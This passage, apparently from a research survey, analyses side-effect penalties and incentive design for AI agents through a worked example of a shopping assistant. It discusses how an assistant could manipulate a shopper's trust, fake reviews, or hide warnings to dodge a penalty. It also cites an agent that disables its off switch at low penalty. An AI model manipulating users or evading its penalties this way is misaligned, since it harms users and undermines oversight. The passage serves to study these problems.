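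A modeller who leaves out the blueprint sees only that a new scale leads to different thermometers, so the algorithm labels the thermometer a decision. If the modeller leaves out the reading instead, the designer is seen to adapt her blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer, so the algorithm labels the thermometer a utility. In general, omitting a decision from the graph causes its effects to be labelled decisions, and omitting a utility causes its direct causes to be labelled utilities.

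Kenton and colleagues argue that these results don't contradict one another. When the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is the relation between blueprints and thermometers. When the graph omits it, the thermometer's mechanism is the overall distribution of thermometers. Both graphs use the same symbol for these two different objects. The way the factory turns blueprints into thermometers can therefore stay the same while the overall distribution of thermometers changes.

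The shopper's decision rule is also a different table in each model. In the variable model it is the four-row table, which the campaign doesn't change, while in the mechanism model it is the two-row table, which the campaign does change. Two designers who disagree about whether the assistant changed how she decides may therefore both be right, because they are talking about different tables.

Whether the purchase counts as her decision also depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph includes her satisfaction with what she buys, and she would buy differently if the products got worse, the purchase is a decision. If the designer includes only the assistant's messages, the reviews and the purchase, the graph omits both her satisfaction and the assistant's commission. Because the purchase directly causes the commission, it is labelled as utility in the commission's place, and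 her choice appears in the graph as the goal of the assistant's decisions.

### Same predictions, different uses

If the models translate into one another, the choice between them is only a matter of notation as far as purchases in the basic example are concerned. All three give the same probability of buying, with or without the campaign and after either kind of review, so no record of campaigns, reviews and purchases could show which model is correct.

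Even so, a translation that preserves probabilities may not preserve counterfactuals. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) distinguishes models that agree on observations, on the effects of interventions and on counterfactuals, and notes that each kind of agreement is strictly stronger than the one before. Suppose a ten-sided die again represents the shopper's unexplained variation. Before the campaign she buys after a bad review only on a roll of 1, and afterwards she buys on any roll from 1 to 9, so the campaign adds purchases on eight of the ten rolls. If she had originally bought only on a roll of 10 instead, the campaign would add purchases on nine rolls and prevent one. Her probability of buying rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in both cases, but a purchase on a roll of 1 is due to the campaign only in the second case. A designer who wants to attribute individual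 purchases to the assistant therefore has to carry over the structural equations as well as the probabilities.

The analyst can also intervene differently in each model. In the variable model she can set trust to 1 and work out what follows, but the mechanism model has no trust variable, so she can only replace the rule. Rubenstein and colleagues argue that models of the same system are consistent only relative to a chosen set of interventions, which should correspond to things somebody could actually do, or at least imagine doing. Their example is a light bulb, which a person can turn off by flipping a switch or by removing the bulb.

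Trust is harder to represent as a variable than the state of a light bulb. Rubenstein and colleagues describe how researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got contradictory results from diet trials. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types that affect heart disease in opposite directions, so two diets could raise the total equally and have opposite effects. A node labelled "trust" could have the same problem if it adds trust in the brand to trust in reviewers. A campaign for either would raise the total, but trust in the brand makes the shopper more likely to buy after a bad review, while trust in reviewers makes her less likely to buy. The mechanism model avoids this problem by recording only how she responds to reviews, though it doesn't explain why she responds that way.

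Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to be clear about how to measure and set every variable and mechanism. The designer could measure trust with a questionnaire if she had reason to believe the answers. To measure the shopper's decision rule, she would have to show the shopper good and bad reviews many times and count the purchases, without the reviews changing the rule.

The models also differ in what other changes they can express. Suppose the shopper learns to spot fake reviews and her rule becomes (0.7, 0.05). Neither value of T corresponds to this rule, so the variable model would need another node or another value, whereas the node R can take the new rule. But trust may also influence whether she gives the firm her card details and whether she recommends it to friends. A single change of T can account for changes in all three decisions, while the mechanism model needs a new rule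 for each. The designer cannot get both advantages just by putting T and the two-row rule in one graph as separate nodes, because Kenton and colleagues require that no value of one variable rule out a value of another, and if T is 1 the rule cannot be (0.9, 0.1).

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, for a class of linear systems, a model of a process over time agrees with a simpler model of where the process settles. The theorem covers only interventions that hold a variable at the same value at every time step. A permanent campaign would be of this kind, but a week-long campaign would not. A designer concerned with the effects of one week's messages therefore cannot rely on this result to replace the unrolled model with its long-run summary.

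When other people are making decisions too, the analyst also has to specify whether they know about the change, as in the job market that Hammond and colleagues describe. Suppose a manufacturer could save money by making a shoddier product that gets good reviews only 40% of the time. Before the campaign, this would cut the shopper's probability of buying from 0.74 to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Afterwards she buys with probability 0.90 either way, so a manufacturer who knows her new rule can save the money without losing sales. A model that changes her behaviour only after the manufacturer has chosen a policy will miss this incentive.

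The choice of model also determines what a side-effect penalty can compare. If the state includes trust, a penalty on state changes can detect the campaign's effect on it. If the state contains only reviews and purchases, detecting that bad reviews no longer affect her purchases requires either a penalty that compares decision rules or a state that includes the rule, as in the unrolled model.

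## What a side-effect penalty registers under each model

A designer can work out the size of each kind of penalty for the trust campaign under both the variable model and the mechanism model. The formula for the state penalty and the choice of baselines come from the published literature, while the results for the shopper are again illustrative calculations.

### Comparing decision rules

A mechanism penalty measures the distance between a person's old mechanism and her new one. A simple version takes the largest change in her probability of buying over all the rows of her table:

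D(π, π′) = max over rows of |π′(buy | row) − π(buy | row)|.

In the mechanism model, the campaign changes the rule from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9), so the penalty is 0.8. In the variable model, the campaign changes no entry in the four-row table, so the penalty is 0.

A designer could instead weight each row by how often it applies. Bad reviews make up a fifth of the total, so in the mechanism model the campaign would score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is also the rise in purchases. But the assistant could escape a weighted penalty by also hiding the bad reviews. The row for bad reviews would then have no weight, although the shopper would still ignore a bad review in another shop. Taking the maximum avoids this problem.

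### Comparing states

The state penalty here is relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues define as

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the actual state, s′ the baseline state, and |S| the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x. In the undiscounted version, it is the highest probability of ever reaching x under any of the agent's policies. The discounted version also lowers this value for each step taken to reach x. The maximum with zero ensures that only losses of reachability count.

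Krakovna and colleagues average over all states because a simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. They tested both measures in a small grid where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Under the simpler measure, the agent took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it. Under relative reachability, it took a slightly longer path and pushed the box to a place where it could be retrieved.

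In the variable model, the shopper has eight possible states: two kinds of review, two levels of trust, and a purchase or a refusal. Suppose that distrust, once lost, never returns. If the assistant does nothing, all eight states are still reachable. Over enough visits, a distrustful shopper will sooner or later show every combination of review and purchase, and the assistant can reach the other four states by running the campaign later. If it runs the campaign now, the four states with distrust are gone for good. The penalty is

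d = (4 × (1 − 0) + 4 × (1 − 1)) / 8 = 0.5.

In the mechanism model, the only states are the four combinations of review and purchase decision. Before the campaign, the rarest is a purchase after a bad review, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per visit. After the campaign, the rarest is a refusal after a bad review, also with probability 0.02. Both will happen eventually, so all four states are reachable with or without the campaign, and the penalty is 0.

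The mechanism penalty therefore doesn't register the campaign if the model includes trust as a variable, and the state penalty doesn't register it if the model omits trust.

Adding the two penalties together would register the campaign in both models if distrust never returned, which is the assumption behind the 0.5. If the shopper instead has a one in ten chance each night of going back to her old rule, as in the unrolled model, the assistant can reach the four distrustful states by waiting, and the undiscounted state penalty falls to 0. The mechanism penalty in the variable model is already 0, so the sum is 0 too. With one visit a day, the shopper would still make 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 extra purchases on average before the trust wore off. A discounted measure would add a small penalty for the wait.

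### A faked review and a lesson

Two other acts show what else the penalties miss. In the first, the assistant fakes reviews so that every review the shopper sees is good. She buys with probability 0.90, the same as after the campaign, but her decision rule is still (0.9, 0.1). In the second, the assistant teaches her to read reviews carefully, and her rule becomes (1.0, 0.0). She then buys with probability 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.0 = 0.80, which is also higher than the original 0.74.

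The lesson changes each entry of the two-row table by 0.1. In the variable model, neither value of trust matches the new rule, so the lesson has to change that model's table too. If it changes only the rows for distrust, the largest change is again 0.1.

| Act | Probability of buying | Mechanism penalty, variable model | Mechanism penalty, mechanism model | State penalty, variable model | State penalty, mechanism model |
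|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust campaign | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Faked reviews | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lesson in reading reviews | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In the variable model, the mechanism penalty applies when the assistant teaches the shopper but not when it runs the campaign. The campaign already sells more than the lesson, so the penalty only gives the assistant more reason to prefer the campaign.

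A better lesson could incur an even larger penalty. Suppose the shopper learns to heed reviews even of brands she trusts, which would protect her against such campaigns. The rows for trust then change from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.0, 0.0), and the mechanism penalty in the variable model rises to 0.9. That is more than the penalty for the campaign in either model.

Neither penalty registers the faked reviews in either model. They don't change her rule, and the assistant can stop faking them at any time, so bad reviews remain reachable. Faking changes a value but has no lasting effect on the listed state, so a designer who objects to it needs a separate rule against deception.

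The state penalty's zeros for the lesson depend on the designer using the same transition function before and after it. If she re-estimated the function afterwards in the mechanism model, she would find that the shopper never declines after a good review and never buys after a bad one. Provided nothing could undo the lesson, two of the four states would be unreachable, and the lesson would incur a penalty of 0.5 because the shopper had stopped making mistakes. The campaign would still score 0, because a persuaded shopper sometimes declines.

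### What a fixed transition function leaves out

Better deviation measures do not cure the state penalty's blindness in the mechanism model. Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability belongs to a family of measures with the form

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)),

where each Vₓ is the value of a state for some purpose x, wₓ is a weight, and f determines which differences count. For relative reachability, each purpose is to reach one particular state. Every Vₓ depends only on the listed state and the fixed transition function. If the actual state and the baseline state have the same listed features, every difference is zero, whatever purposes the designer includes.

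A fixed transition function can include a small part of the campaign's effect. The next state may depend on the assistant's last action, so the function can make a purchase more likely on the visit right after the campaign, but not on the tenth visit, because nothing in the state carries the effect forward.

The mechanism penalty has a matching weakness. A designer can turn any mechanism change into a value change by adding a node, which reduces the mechanism penalty to zero. She might do this with good intentions, for example by adding a node for trust because it helps her predict sales.

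Another option is to compare the probabilities of outcomes, a suggestion that Lindner and colleagues take from Armstrong and Levinstein. They had in mind chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances make any two histories diverge and a comparison of single histories exaggerates the agent's impact. For the shopper, the four combinations of review and purchase have these probabilities:

| | Good review, buys | Good review, declines | Bad review, buys | Bad review, declines |
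|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Trust campaign | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Faked reviews | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lesson | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Half the sum of the absolute differences from the first row is 0.16 for the campaign, 0.20 for the faked reviews and 0.10 for the lesson, so this penalty registers all three acts without a trust variable. But the probabilities have to come from a forecast that includes the shopper's new rule, and an agent with a fixed transition function cannot make that forecast. Lindner and colleagues knew of no side-effect penalty that worked this way.

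*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), a benchmark for testing agents, does something similar by running the world forward. Its world is a grid of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which small disturbances can spread. After an agent finishes its task, the benchmark samples a thousand further states, does the same for a run without the agent, and measures how much the average pattern of cells differs between the two. A shop could likewise compare a thousand later visits by customers who did and did not see the campaign. The shop would detect the new rule because it would be observing actual purchases, but the results would come too late to deter the campaign unless the designer used them to train the next assistant.

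### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the main alternative to relative reachability. In attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide this sum by a scaling term and multiply it by a weight before subtracting it from the task reward. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. In one grid, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Damage tends to affect many goals at once, so even arbitrary ones will probably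 register it.

In the variable model, this penalty can register the campaign. For example, an auxiliary reward might give one point whenever the shopper declines after a bad review. If the assistant has no control over reviews, it could earn 0.18 points per visit before the campaign but only 0.02 per visit from then on. With an auxiliary reward for sales, the penalty also registers the campaign, because it counts gains as well as losses, but the effect is much smaller. An assistant that did nothing today could still run the campaign tomorrow, so by waiting it would lose only one visit's worth of extra sales, or 0.16 points. Turner and colleagues found the same weakness with an agent that could disable its own off switch at either of two moments. Disabling it at the first moment incurred hardly any penalty, because the agent could have waited for the second.

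In the mechanism model, the campaign can affect the auxiliary values only through the next purchase. The lesson has no lasting effect on these values in either model.

If the designer added the shopper's reading skill to the state, both penalties could register the lesson, but they would treat it just like the campaign. If the skill were permanent, the states in which she lacked it would be unreachable, and relative reachability would penalize the lesson by 0.5 too. Lindner and colleagues argue that with current deviation measures, somebody must still specify which changes are good. In their example, a chemical plant's controller is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a process that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste, and changing the penalty's weight doesn't correct this.

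Both measures also concern what the agent itself could achieve. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical. If the assistant can place and cancel orders, it can still bring about every purchase outcome, no matter how poorly the shopper now chooses for herself.

### The shopper's own learning

If the baseline is the starting state, a penalty that registers changes in the shopper also penalizes the assistant for what she learns on her own. Suppose a few disappointing purchases would teach her to read reviews carefully. Once her rule had become (1.0, 0.0), the mechanism penalty would be 0.1 on every later visit, even though the assistant had done nothing. The assistant could avoid the penalty by keeping her from learning this, for example by hiding other customers' warnings about fake reviews.

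*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise test for this kind of motive. The test sets the task reward to zero, so the agent receives only the side-effect term. The agent has an interference incentive if any policy then scores better than the default policy, such as doing nothing. In the shopper example, doing nothing incurs a penalty of 0.1 per visit once she has learned, while keeping her ignorant incurs no penalty.

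In the sushi experiment from the 2018 paper, agents with a starting-state baseline took the dish away under both relative reachability and attainable utility, scoring 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. Agents with an inaction baseline scored close to 1, and an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Turner and colleagues also found that their method blocked a pallet on its way to a human when they used the starting state as the baseline. The humans in these grids are simple processes that receive a dish or a pallet, so extending the results to a person's learning is an inference from the formula.

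An inaction baseline removes this motive, because the shopper also learns in the comparison world. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues prove that their reward term, which compares the agent with a default policy run from the start, creates no interference incentive in a deterministic environment. The proof doesn't cover a shopper whose choices are partly random, such as one who buys nine times in ten.

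A lesson from the assistant still departs from inaction, so its penalty is still 0.1. The penalty for a warning can be much larger. Suppose a rival is about to win the shopper's trust with a campaign, and the assistant warns her in time. Her rule becomes (0.9, 0.9) in the comparison world but stays at (0.9, 0.1) in the actual world. In the mechanism model, the warning therefore gets a mechanism penalty of 0.8, the same as the assistant would get for running such a campaign itself. Relative reachability does better here because it counts only losses. In the variable model, the warning keeps all eight states reachable, so its penalty is zero.

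The designer also has to define inaction. A shopping assistant that does nothing might show no reviews, or all of them sorted by date, and the shopper would learn different habits in each case. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default policy to future work. In their 2018 experiments, they used a perfect model of the environment to calculate what would happen if the agent did nothing. Doing the same for a shopper would require a model of how she would have changed without the assistant.

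The campaign's total penalty depends on when inaction begins in the comparison world. Suppose each sale earns the assistant one point and the designer multiplies the state penalty by a weight β. If the assistant never acts in the comparison world, the campaign incurs a penalty of 0.5β and earns an extra 0.16 points on every visit, so the penalty outweighs the gain for any β above 0.32. If the designer instead compares each action with doing nothing on that step alone, the campaign incurs the 0.5β penalty only once. Over a hundred visits it earns 16 extra points, so β would have to exceed 32 for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

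The stepwise comparison can also remove an agent's reason to stop harm that is already under way. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door, so it has no reason to do so. An assistant that signed the shopper up for months of persuasive newsletters would similarly have no reason to cancel them.

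Comparing with a world where the agent never acted does give the agent a reason to close the door or cancel the newsletters, but also to undo good effects, for example by making the shopper forget what it taught her. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on it. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to separate the consequences of the agent's completed task, which it should leave alone, from its other effects, which it could undo. In the shopper's graph, trust is a cause of the purchase, so the assistant could try to undo the trust it built but should not talk her into returning the kettle.

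In the mechanism model, however, the undiscounted state penalty for the campaign is 0 under all three baselines, because no baseline can make up for a variable missing from the state. The shopper's learning is also missing from the state, so the assistant has no incentive to prevent it.

### Effects on other agents

Most work on impact measures treats other agents as part of the environment. In one of Turner and colleagues' grids, the agent has to avoid bumping into a human who paces back and forth. They chose the stepwise baseline partly to allow for human responses, but they model those responses as transitions between states. Wainwright and Eckersley say that a full account of side effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, including for interactions with other agents. They put this beyond the scope of their benchmark, whose first version has no multi-agent tasks.

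*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) suggested that rules of thumb for considering other agents could complement general impact penalties. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, went further and defined classes of negative side effects by how they affect the agency of others. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, objected that earlier measures considered only the acting agent's own future abilities. They reward an agent for the returns that others can expect after it finishes. One version of the reward uses

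min(V(s), V(s₀)),

where V(s) is another agent's expected return from the final state and V(s₀) its expected return from the initial state. The acting agent loses reward for making others worse off and gains nothing for making them better off.

Applied to the shopper, this approach would penalize the assistant for the campaign but not for the lesson. Suppose that reviews are accurate unless the assistant fakes them, and that a good product is worth 1 to her and a bad one −1. She gains 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 per visit before any influence, 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54 after the campaign, and 0.80 after the lesson. She also gains only 0.54 while the assistant is faking reviews, but this ends when the faking does. Alamdari and colleagues have a separate formula for agents that act at the same time, which would count that loss while it lasts.

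The result still depends on the model because the other agents' returns are a function of the state. The campaign can reduce those returns only if the designer includes trust, or something like it, in the state. Alamdari and colleagues also assume that the other agents are not learning. In the version where agents act simultaneously, everyone else follows a fixed policy so that the next state depends only on the present state and the acting agent's choice. This keeps the mathematics manageable but excludes any change to another agent's decision rule.

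More recent work has kept much of this structure. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines a side-effect penalty with theory of mind, meaning reasoning about what others think and want, but the penalty still uses the stepwise inaction state as its baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as a common baseline in the side-effects literature. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures require observable states and so apply only to fairly simple environments such as grids. A person's decision rule is especially hard to observe.

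Researchers have also begun to test for side effects in agents built on large language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents receive requests for favours, some of which would harm a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the harm rate among them from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so the agents were safer partly because they cooperated less. Automatic reports of downstream errors seemed to help the agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much fuel an agent will use to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention. Both tests measure harm to others, such as broken code or dead animals, but not changes in how anyone decides.

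Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith come closer to the shopper's case in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*. They define epistemic side effects as unintended changes to what agents know or believe. In *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), they show that an existing method for avoiding physical side effects can also avoid epistemic ones in certain cases, and they leave the other cases as an open problem.

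## Treating beliefs and preferences as a protected part of the state

A designer who lists the shopper's trust as a variable can penalize changes to it, or she can remove the assistant's reason for changing it by giving no credit for sales that result from a change in trust. The penalty still applies when trust changes by accident, whereas an assistant that gets no credit for changing trust also won't try to keep it where it was.

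### Reasons to influence a variable

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well in a test. Her decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so she has a reason to influence attendance. Fewer illnesses among the students would also help, but she can't do anything about those. Carey and colleagues said she had a control incentive on attendance. Everitt and colleagues renamed this an instrumental control incentive, because the agent uses the variable as a tool.

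To define it, let d be some other decision the agent could have made, and X_d the value the variable X would then have taken. U(X_d) is the agent's utility if it keeps its actual decision but X takes the value X_d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a d such that

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where o is what the agent observes and both averages assume that it follows π*. Suppose the assistant earns one point per sale and can either run the trust campaign or do nothing. The best policy is to run it, which earns 0.90 points per visit. If the assistant ran the campaign but trust stayed where it would have been without one, it would earn 0.74. The two numbers differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on trust. (The shopper's figures are again illustrative, and so are all the calculations from them below.)

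Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility, so a designer can test for such incentives without any numbers. In the variable model, a path runs from the campaign to trust, then to the purchase and the commission, so the test picks out trust. In the mechanism model, the designer has left trust out and the campaign can affect the commission only through the purchase, so the test picks out only the purchase. An honest recommendation also earns its commission through the purchase, so the smaller diagram doesn't distinguish it from a campaign that teaches the shopper to ignore bad reviews. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams.

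A path shows that an incentive is possible, but whether one exists depends on the probabilities and rewards. Suppose the assistant can also fake reviews, which sells just as much as the campaign. Faking is then also optimal, and under that policy the shopper buys 90% of the time whether or not she trusts the brand. The definition requires trust to make a difference under every optimal policy, so the assistant no longer has an instrumental control incentive on trust. If faking reduced its reward by a hundredth of a point, the incentive would return.

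The result can also depend on what the designer counts as the agent. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, considers a program that estimates the reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent, its reward depends on the future state it brings about, so it has an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, no path runs from its choice through the future state to the estimate, so the change in that state is a side effect. The physical program is the same in both cases. Carey adds that the results are sensitive to which parts of a system the modeller treats as mechanisms and which as variables.

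### Impact incentives

After the campaign, the shopper also buys badly reviewed goods in other shops. The assistant earns no commission on those purchases, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. But an assistant that maximizes its commission will still run the campaign, which changes what she buys in those shops.

Carey defines an impact incentive to cover such cases. The designer chooses a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. A variable is subject to an impact incentive if every optimal policy puts it further than the threshold from its value under the baseline policy. In the diagram, both the variable and the utility have to be downstream of the decision, but the path from the decision to the utility need not pass through the variable. In Carey's example, a recommender shows persuasive videos only because users already like to click on them, but it still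 changes the users' preferences.

A side-effect penalty limits the size of the impact but creates a new instrumental control incentive. If the designer penalizes any departure of trust from its baseline, the assistant's utility depends on trust, so it gains by holding trust at the baseline. Carey thinks this is appropriate when the designer knows what value the variable should have. For example, the designer may want a recommender to suppress posts from people who are trying to draw users into political extremism. If the designer objects only to deliberate manipulation by the recommender, and users should be free to discover new interests, Carey suggests removing the incentive instead.

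### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to remove an agent's incentive to influence delicate parts of the state, which they define as parts that are hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. A reward can be hard to specify because people disagree about which political views are better, or think it wrong for a company to rank them. The law may also forbid the reward, as when an agent would profit from moving a market price. How much a shopper should trust a brand is also hard to express as a number.

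The designer divides the state into a delicate part Z and a remainder, which Farquhar and colleagues call robust. She also chooses a default action ā and works out Z_ā, the course that Z would take if the agent chose ā. The agent then picks the action a with the highest expected value of

U(a, Z_ā).

U(a, Z_ā) is the total reward if a has its normal effects on the robust state while Z follows its default course. The calculation assumes that the agent's later actions come from the policy it currently expects to follow. The difference between U(a, Z_ā) and U(ā, Z_ā) is the path-specific effect of the action, the part that reaches the reward without passing through Z. In the diagram for this objective, no path leads from the action to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

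With the shopper's trust held at 0, the campaign adds 0.74 − 0.74 = 0 to sales per visit, compared with 0.16 under an ordinary objective. Faking the reviews still adds 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16, because it changes the reviews and not her trust. The lesson in reading reviews adds 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06. But if the designer protects the shopper's reading skill as well as her trust, the lesson also adds 0, so the assistant has no reason to teach it.

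A value of 0 makes the assistant indifferent to the campaign. It won't give up sales to run it, but the objective doesn't discourage running it if doing so loses no sales.

The method needs a variable to hold fixed. In the mechanism model, the purchase is the only variable between the campaign and the commission. If the designer held the purchase at its default value, honest recommendations would also be worth 0, and the assistant would have no incentive to sell. In the unrolled model, she could protect the node for the decision rule. With the rule held at (0.9, 0.1), the campaign is worth 0 and the faked reviews are worth 0.16, the same values as when she protects trust.

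A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), an essay about an early version of the method, gives the example of a recommender that suggests five posts one after another. The user leaves the site at the first post she doesn't click. She clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but if she does, she grows so fond of pandas that she clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring 0.97. If the designer holds the user's opinion of pandas at its original value, the panda posts count for only 0.66 clicks, so the recommender shows cats.

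### Choosing the default course

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to fill in the delicate state.

| Baseline | How the designer fills in the delicate state | For the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Simulates it under a default policy that she considers trustworthy | Trust as it would develop if the assistant listed products in random order |
| State | Applies an assumed rule for how it changes by itself | Trust rises slightly each month |
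| Fixed | Keeps its present value | Trust stays at 0 |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires simulating the whole system. A fixed value is much easier to use and suits a state that would change little anyway. Whichever method the designer chooses, the value she fills in must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent would again have a reason to influence it.

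Several earlier proposals are special cases. Everitt and colleagues, for example, suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked on as she originally was, and they thought a designer might achieve this by training it to predict clicks on each post as if the user had seen only that post. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a fixed baseline, since the model stays the same while the real user changes.

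The objective is hard to measure because it combines two courses of events for the same person. Suppose good service makes the shopper loyal to the shop, and loyalty affects both how often she visits and how much she trusts the brand. The designer must calculate the shopper's visits using her loyalty after the assistant's action, but her trust using the loyalty she would have had under the default action. No shopper can have both histories, so an experiment cannot measure the combination directly. Farquhar and colleagues note that this problem does not arise for effects over a single time step, and that a designer can calculate longer-term effects in a simulation.

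### Barging and content recommendation

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push her into a river. An ordinary agent pushes her in, takes the short path and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective holds the person's position fixed when it evaluates its actions, so it takes the long path and gets 1. The researchers also scored both agents with an extra penalty of 11 for pushing, to represent what the designer really wants. With this penalty, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the other agent still scores 1.

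They then made the agent choose at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, since she was no longer in the way. Its average return rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty included. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage in many cases. It is more worrying in the shopper's case, since an assistant that had won her trust by accident would treat that trust as a fact about the world and could start recommending badly reviewed goods because she would now buy them.

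Farquhar and colleagues took the other simulation from earlier work by Krueger and colleagues. It is closer to a real recommender. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and each recommender is a small neural network with a single layer of 100 units. A recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, so they turn up more often, and users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. The networks learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best ones replace the worst. This selection favors recommenders that make their users more predictable, so Farquhar and colleagues changed the score it uses. They treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, on the view that a recommender may win loyalty through good service but should not try to change what people like.

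Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Prediction accuracy stayed about the same, and loyalty developed as before. Computing the new scores added less than 15% to training time.

But the drift did not stop. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because the simulated users always grow fonder of what they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows them the same topics, so their preferences drift faster, although it gains nothing from the drift. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first because it slowed learning, but later increased it because it made the recommenders more accurate.

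### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Ordinary good recommendations are enough to change the simulated users, so they are not stable in this sense.

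One bad outcome is enough to show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that a system is stable. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since these preferences already withstand pressure from many sides, but they caution that the posts a user finds most interesting may be the ones that radicalize her. Similarly, if the assistant earns its sales by recommending good products, the shopper may come to rely on it and stop reading reviews. Designing the objective to protect her trust would not prevent this.

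### The mutual-information objection

Armstrong and Gorman argue that a path-specific objective can also fail to remove the incentive it targets. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. A new player who loses to a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon may think the weapon decided the match and buy one. The designer tries to prevent this by having the system evaluate each match as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

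This works if the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that plays exactly like a cheap one. The player learns how to use a sword from either opponent, and only the ranking differs between the two matches. But suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. The player who loses to it ranks maces higher and also starts to learn how to use one. These two changes always occur together in the data, so a model can predict the purchase equally well from the player's ranking or from the new skill. If the model relies on skill, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its prediction, and the system keeps pushing the mace.

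Suppose the campaign also makes the shopper familiar with the brand's products. The shop's records then contain shoppers who know the products and trust the brand, and shoppers who do neither. Once the designer holds trust at its old value, the campaign is worth 0 if the assistant's model attributes all the extra sales to trust, 0.16 if it attributes them all to familiarity, and 0.08 if it splits them evenly. To separate the two effects, the shop would need data on shoppers who know the products but distrust the brand. Armstrong and Gorman warn that such cases may be so rare and odd that a system could base its treatment of everyone on a few eccentrics.

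In the comments below the essay, the researchers behind the original proposal agreed that a variable can change as a side effect even if the agent has no incentive to control it. Armstrong and Gorman's side replied that the danger was greater, because the agent could learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable. Their objection seems strongest when the agent learns about people from past records. If a designer specifies the causal model instead, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their simulations, she decides which variable causes the purchases.

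### Penalizing shifts in preferences

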